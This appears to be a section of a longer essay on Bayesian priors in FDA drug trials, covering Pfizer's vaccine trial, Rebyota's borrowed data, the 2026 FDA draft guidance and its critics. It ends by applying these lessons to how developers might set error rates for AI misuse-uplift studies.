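Drug companies already submit Bayesian analyses of their own products to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can be sold. The FDA lets the company, known as the sponsor, propose the prior and then judges whether to accept it. The prior made no difference to the verdict in Pfizer's covid vaccine trial, but it probably decided the verdict in the trial of Rebyota, a treatment for a gut infection.

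### Pfizer's vaccine trial

Pfizer and its partner BioNTech vaccinated half of their participants, gave the other half a placebo, and counted how many people in each group caught covid. Vaccine efficacy, VE, is the share of cases that the vaccine prevents. With two groups of equal size, it determines what share of all the cases should occur in the vaccine group, θ:

$$\theta = \frac{1 - VE}{2 - VE}$$

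A vaccine with no effect gives a θ of one half. At 30% efficacy, the minimum Pfizer set out to beat, θ is 0.7/1.7, or about 41%.

Pfizer's protocol for the trial gives θ a Beta(0.700102, 1) prior, which is equivalent to adding 0.7 of an imaginary case to the vaccine group and one to the placebo group. The prior's mean corresponds to 30% efficacy, which Pfizer called pessimistic, but the prior is very wide. Its 95% range runs from about a 27-fold increase in cases to a 99.5% reduction.

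Pfizer planned four interim analyses and a final one. The vaccine would succeed at any of them if the posterior probability that efficacy exceeded 30% was high enough.

| Analysis | Total cases | Most cases allowed in the vaccine group | Probability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interim | 32 | 6 | 99.5% |
| Second interim | 62 | 15 | 99.5% |
| Third interim | 92 | 25 | 99.5% |
| Fourth interim | 120 | 35 | 99.5% |
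| Final | 164 | 53 | 98.6% |

Five chances to succeed would normally raise the risk of a false success, as repeated looks did in the earlier simulations. Pfizer set its cut-offs high enough to keep that risk below 2.5% over the whole trial, so its Bayesian analysis also came with a classical guarantee on the rate of false successes. Pfizer calculated that a vaccine with only 30% efficacy would pass 2.1% of the time, one with 50% efficacy 44% of the time and one with 60% efficacy 87% of the time.

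The prior could do little harm under these rules. Before any data, it gives a 54% probability that efficacy exceeds 30%, far below the 98.6% required. Replacing it with a prior that treats every value of θ as equally plausible would not change the final limit of 53 cases.

The result was also overwhelming, with 8 cases among 17,411 vaccinated people and 162 among 17,511 people given the placebo. *New, Shorter Small-Sample Intervals for Vaccine Efficacy* reanalyses these published counts and gives an efficacy of 94.8% (interval 90.3% to 97.6%) with a Bayesian method and 95.0% (90.0% to 97.9%) with a standard classical method. A prior centred on 30% efficacy would have needed the weight of about 3,200 imaginary cases, instead of fewer than two, to bring the posterior probability below 98.6%.

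The extra digits in the prior's first number, 0.700102, come from a rounding error and don't reflect detailed knowledge. Senn (2021), a statistician, guesses that Pfizer started with the common default, Beta(1, 1), and adjusted it to match the 30% hurdle. The arithmetic supports his guess. Solving for the first number exactly gives 0.7, while rounding θ to 0.4118 first gives 0.4118/0.5882, or 0.700102. Gasparini (2024), in *On Some Modeling Issues in Estimating Vaccine Efficacy*, disagrees with Senn's published analysis on the choice of prior, among other things, but no plausible choice would have changed the verdict.

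### Rebyota and the borrowed trial

Rebyota is a preparation of gut bacteria from donated stool, meant to prevent repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a common cause of diarrhoea after antibiotics. Its main trial had trouble recruiting. According to *A Comparison of Currently Available and Investigational Fecal Microbiota Transplant Products*, a review of such treatments, the FDA recommended that the sponsor borrow data from its own earlier, similar trial. In the main trial, 180 people received Rebyota and 87 received a placebo.

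*Controversies in the Prevention and Treatment of Clostridioides difficile Infection in Adults* reports that in the new trial alone, treatment succeeded in 71% of the Rebyota group and 62% of the placebo group. A Bayesian model that combined both trials changed the estimates to 70% and 58%, widening the gap from 9 percentage points to about 12, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 23.3. (Another review, *Clostridioides difficile infections; new treatments and future perspectives*, gives slightly different rates of 70.6% and 57.5%.) The posterior probability that Rebyota was better than the placebo was 98.6%, above the FDA's cut-off of 97.5%.

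Without the earlier trial, Rebyota would probably have missed that cut-off. A simple calculation from the raw percentages, with a flat prior, gives a probability of superiority of a little over 92%. A classical test would also have failed to reach significance at the FDA's usual level. The borrowed data probably made the difference even though the width of the interval implies that they carried only about a quarter as much weight as the new trial.

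*Controversies in the Prevention and Treatment of Clostridioides difficile Infection in Adults* reports that the model's result met the "lower threshold" for superiority, so the plan evidently also included a stricter one that Rebyota did not meet. The FDA approved Rebyota in 2022.

The borrowed evidence came from a placebo-controlled trial, and the FDA both suggested borrowing it and set the cut-off. The sponsor also had to persuade the agency, which could have asked for another trial. These facts count against the criticism that the company used its own favourable evidence to rescue a disappointing trial. But the verdict did depend on the decision to borrow, and a sponsor able to decide alone would have had a strong incentive to borrow.

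### What the FDA asks for

In January 2026, the FDA set out its expectations in a draft guidance document, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The agency had promised the industry this guidance in negotiations over the fees companies pay for reviews. It was still a draft in late March, when the medical journal *JAMA* published three commentaries on it. Even a final version would not be binding, because FDA guidance contains only recommendations unless it cites a law or regulation.

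The success rule, as Ji describes it, requires the probability that the effect, d, exceeds a threshold, a, to be greater than a cut-off, c. The FDA describes several ways to choose a and c.

One way to choose a and c is to calibrate them to the type I error rate. The analyst sets a to zero, then uses algebra or simulation to find a value of c that lets a useless drug pass no more than 2.5% of the time. Pfizer's approach was similar, except that it set a at 30% efficacy. The FDA considers this calibration suitable for trials that use Bayesian methods to allow interim decisions, or whose priors contain little information.

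Alternatively, the sponsor and the FDA can interpret the posterior probability directly. If it gives a 98% chance that the drug works, they can ask whether a 2% chance that it doesn't is small enough for the disease in question. The FDA warns that the prior must then summarize the outside evidence accurately and comprehensively. A sponsor can also base the decision rule on the relative harm of approving a useless drug and rejecting a good one.

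A sponsor needs the FDA's agreement to ignore its trial's type I error rate. The sponsor then has to simulate other measures, such as how often a positive verdict would be correct if the true effects followed a given prior. The FDA wants sponsors to repeat those simulations with priors that differ from the one in the analysis, including pessimistic ones. Otherwise a sponsor could choose an optimistic prior and use the same prior to show that its trial would seldom give a wrong verdict.

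For a prior that borrows outside evidence, the list of required documents is long. The sponsor should:

- specify the prior in full in the protocol and justify it
- describe every source it used, and every source it left out and why
- include evidence that points against the drug
- state how many patients the prior is worth
- plan further analyses with other reasonable priors
- submit all of this early enough for the FDA to respond before the trial starts

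The request for excluded sources is most useful against selective reporting. A company with five earlier trials could preregister its prior in full detail and still borrow only from the trial with the most favorable results. The FDA therefore wants sponsors to set their criteria for including studies before searching for them. It also suggests that sponsors may benefit from deciding how much to borrow while still blinded to the earlier trials' results.

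### When the prior and the data disagree

A prior-data conflict occurs when the new results would be surprising if the prior were right. The FDA wants sponsors to simulate such conflicts before the trial, including the case where the drug has no effect.

The FDA gives the example of a company testing a drug in children after it has been shown to work in adults. If the company used the adult results as its prior at full weight, the drug could meet the usual success criteria before any child took part. The sceptical prior in the earlier calculations had the same defect, since the AI model passed without a trial. The FDA's remedy is to give the earlier evidence less weight.

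Static discounting sets in advance how much to borrow from an earlier trial. With a discount factor of 0.3, for instance, 100 patients from that trial count as 30. In dynamic discounting, the amount borrowed depends on the new data. One method is a mixture prior, which combines a component based on the earlier trial with a vague one and gives each a starting weight.

Suppose an earlier trial found that a drug improved a symptom score by 15 points, and that both it and the new trial have a standard error of 5 points. In the prior, the analyst gives the earlier result half the weight and gives the other half to a vague bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50 points. If the new trial finds an improvement of 14 points, the weight on the earlier trial rises to 88%. If the new trial finds no improvement, the weight falls to 43%.

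This protection depends on the width of the vague component, which few readers would check. If the analyst makes that component ten times wider, the weight on the earlier trial rises to 88% even when the new trial finds no improvement. A very wide component spreads its probability so thinly that it gives almost every result a low probability, so the earlier trial fits better by comparison. The wider prior looks more cautious but makes the analysis rely more on the earlier trial. A wide prior was misleading in a similar way for the Bayes factor. The FDA acknowledges that dynamic methods have more settings for the sponsor to choose and justify, but it prefers them in many cases because they borrow less when the evidence conflicts.

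### Why the benefit and the risk arrive together

In a simple trial, a company cannot use an informative prior to improve a good drug's chance of success if the FDA holds the type I error rate at 2.5%.

If the new trial's standard error is still 5 points and the earlier trial was a quarter the size, the earlier result gives a prior centred on 15 points with a standard deviation of 10. The table compares a drug that does nothing with one that really improves the score by 14 points.

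| Prior and cut-off | Improvement the trial must show | Chance that the useless drug passes | Chance that the good drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, 97.5% | 9.8 points | 2.5% | 80% |
| Informative prior, 97.5% | 7.2 points | 7.5% | 91% |
| Informative prior, 99.2% | 9.8 points | 2.5% | 80% |

The informative prior lowers the improvement that the trial must show, which makes it easier for both the good drug and the useless drug to pass. To bring the error rate back to 2.5%, the FDA would have to raise the cut-off to 99.2%. The trial would then have to show an improvement of 9.8 points again, the same as with no prior.

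No prior could raise this trial's power without also raising its error rate. Any rule for the trial amounts to a list of results that count as a pass. Classical theory shows that, among all the lists that would pass a useless drug 2.5% of the time, "9.8 points or more" gives a good drug the best chance of passing. More complicated trials can behave a little differently, but a sponsor that gains power from a prior has usually accepted a higher error rate.

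The FDA accepts that borrowing typically raises the type I error rate, but it advises against using that increase to measure a prior's influence. This is mainly because the error rate is calculated assuming the drug has no effect, while the sponsor is borrowing evidence that it does. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek make the same argument in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, one of the *JAMA* commentaries. They see it as a major break with the past that the FDA no longer insists on type I error control for informative priors.

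The argument is sound if the earlier evidence is sound. In the example, if drugs' true effects followed the informative prior, less than 2.5% of the drugs that passed would be useless. But if half the drugs in such trials did nothing and half improved the score by 14 points, 7.6% of those that passed under the informative prior would be useless, compared with 3.0% of those that passed under the flat prior. The FDA has to judge which case applies, and it can't do so from the new trial.

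### The case against informative priors

The most sceptical *JAMA* commentary came from Evans, Fleming, Janes and Dodd, who all have long experience with clinical trials. They accept that Bayesian methods have been useful in some settings but warn, as quoted in Gelman's *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026), that these methods can "compromise evidentiary and integrity standards". The dangers they list include a "loss of objectivity by incorporating sponsor- or investigator-specific priors" and reliance on strong assumptions that may be impossible to verify.

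The objection that priors are subjective is hard to dismiss when money is at stake. Two companies could run identical trials and get identical results, but receive different verdicts because they had proposed different priors. A fixed classical test would give both companies the same verdict.

Replicability is a deeper problem. Regulators ask for a large trial after a promising small one partly to check whether the first result was luck. If the company feeds the small trial's result into the analysis of the large one, the check is no longer independent. The Rebyota trial alone would probably not have met the FDA's standard, so its success depended partly on the earlier trial's result.

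Companies also tend to continue with drugs that did well early on, and some of those drugs did well by luck. Suppose the company in the last example runs a large trial only if the small one shows an improvement of at least 10 points. About 16% of useless drugs would pass, and their small trials would show an average improvement of about 15 points, which is the informative prior in the table. The company could report every number honestly and still give the FDA a prior based entirely on luck.

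These objections rest on what philosophers call error statistics, the view that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the method would probably have given a different result had the claim been false. A posterior probability of 98% does not show that by itself. In the table, an analyst with the informative prior can report that she is at least 97.5% sure that a drug works, even though her method passes useless drugs three times as often as the standard test. Her calculation may be correct, but a regulator that handles hundreds of applications needs to know how often the method will give the wrong answer.

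### The Bayesian replies

Gelman agrees with much of this. He thinks analysts should be open about all their assumptions, and that when they use an informative prior, they should also publish a result with a noninformative prior or a classical estimate. He also gives "centering your prior from a noisy past estimate" as an example of a bad prior, which is the problem with the priors for the lucky drugs above.

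Gelman also rejects outright the claim by Evans and colleagues that Bayesian methods give up some of the benefits of randomisation. He replies that Bayesian analysts depend on randomisation for the likelihood, since it ensures that the comparison between the groups is fair. He seems right about a prior added to an intact randomised trial. The criticism is stronger when a company enlarges its control group with patients from outside the trial, because nobody assigned those patients at random. The FDA says that borrowing from randomised comparisons requires fewer and more plausible assumptions.

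Gelman says the need for assumptions depends on the trial. When a trial is large and clean, as Pfizer's vaccine trial was, a Bayesian analysis makes little difference and the classical interval is fine. When data are sparse or biased, the classical answer may not be good enough to act on. The analysis then needs more information, which he would rather see written down as a prior. Most uplift studies have sparse or biased data, which strengthens the case for a Bayesian analysis and makes the choice of prior matter more.

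Gelman and colleagues also question whether the existing system is as objective as its defenders suggest. They cite a survey of 912 FDA applications in which the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning when explaining decisions. It approved some drugs on a later review after reinterpreting the old evidence, without any new data. In February 2026, an FDA official refused to consider Moderna's flu vaccine because the company had not compared it with high-dose vaccines in older adults, and the agency reversed the decision a week later. If regulators already use prior knowledge informally, publishing a prior at least lets outsiders criticise it.

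Lee, Harrell, LaVange and Spiegelhalter wrote a second supportive commentary, arguing that Bayesian analysis answers a regulator's real question, whether the drug works, by giving the probability of a benefit. Gelman shares their general view but dislikes this framing, because effects vary between people and what matters is their size. His objection is also a reason to report the whole distribution of possible uplift when estimating misuse risk, not only the probability that uplift exceeds one threshold. Harrell also welcomed the guidance separately in *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), which notes that the FDA has for the first time proposed purely Bayesian measures of how well a trial performs.

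The industry trade group BIO has asked the FDA to go further and recognise Bayesian methods as a general framework, not just a niche tool for rare diseases and children's medicine, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. BIO argued that formally using relevant earlier evidence may be more efficient than requiring several standalone trials, which are the independent checks that the critics want to keep. BIO may be right, but its members would save a lot of money if the FDA agreed.

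### Who should choose the prior?

A commenter on Gelman's post thought the debate about subjectivity missed the main problem, which he saw as a conflict of interest. He asked why a regulator would let a drug company choose the prior when the regulator's staff could specify it.

Gelman replied that the company may choose the prior as long as it justifies the choice. He pointed out that companies already choose the statistical model and the effect size they use to plan the trial, and said he would apply the same scrutiny to those. Another commenter said that someone who wanted to cheat would find better ways to do it than through the prior. That fits the earlier simulations, in which switching outcomes or misreading a weak test did at least as much damage as the prior. A third commenter said that an analyst who wants to convince the FDA has to use the FDA's prior, or one that it has agreed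 to.

That last comment describes the drug system best. The sponsor writes the prior, but it counts only if a sceptical reader accepts it before the trial. Gelman and colleagues' own rules for a good analysis require the prior to be clearly stated and readers to be able to assess its influence on the result. Those rules would expose a slanted prior but wouldn't stop anyone from using it, so they are enough only if one of the readers has the power to reject the prior.

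Their advice to scrutinise both the prior and the data model once the results arrive, and to revise either if necessary, would be risky without such a reader. An independent scientist should follow it, since a prior that conflicts badly with the data may be wrong. But a sponsor could use it to drop a prior that had produced a result it didn't like. If a protocol permits revisions, the sponsor should also have to report the original analysis.

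### The error rate for a misuse study

An AI developer that copied the FDA's procedure exactly would control the wrong error. The developer should simulate an AI model whose uplift is exactly at the effect threshold, rather than one with no effect, as a drug company does. It should then report how often that model would pass, which is the rate of false reassurance.

The default prior needs the same care. Gelman recommends sceptical priors centred on zero for clinical trials, and a developer could cite that advice for a misuse study, where such a prior favours the developer by pulling the estimated effect towards zero.

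Calibrating the cut-off would remove the sceptical prior's advantage. In the earlier calculations for the Hong trial, the AI model passed the 5% cut-off with the sceptical prior (0.8%) but not with the flat one (7.7%). If a regulator let a model that exactly doubles success pass only 5% of the time, the cut-off for the sceptical prior would have to drop to about 0.6%, assuming the same standard error. The AI model would then fail under both priors.

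The same rule would cancel an honest prior along with a developer's biased one. If an independent panel had good reasons to expect little uplift, its opinion would not count, and a harmless model would need a larger trial to pass. The FDA can make an exception for a sponsor with strong earlier evidence because it sees that evidence, agrees to the plan before the trial and can refuse approval afterwards.

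None of the institutes and auditors discussed earlier approves an AI developer's statistical plan and then decides whether the model goes on sale, as the FDA does for drugs. A developer can therefore exempt its own uplift study from controlling the rate of false reassurance, whereas a drug company would have to request that exemption.
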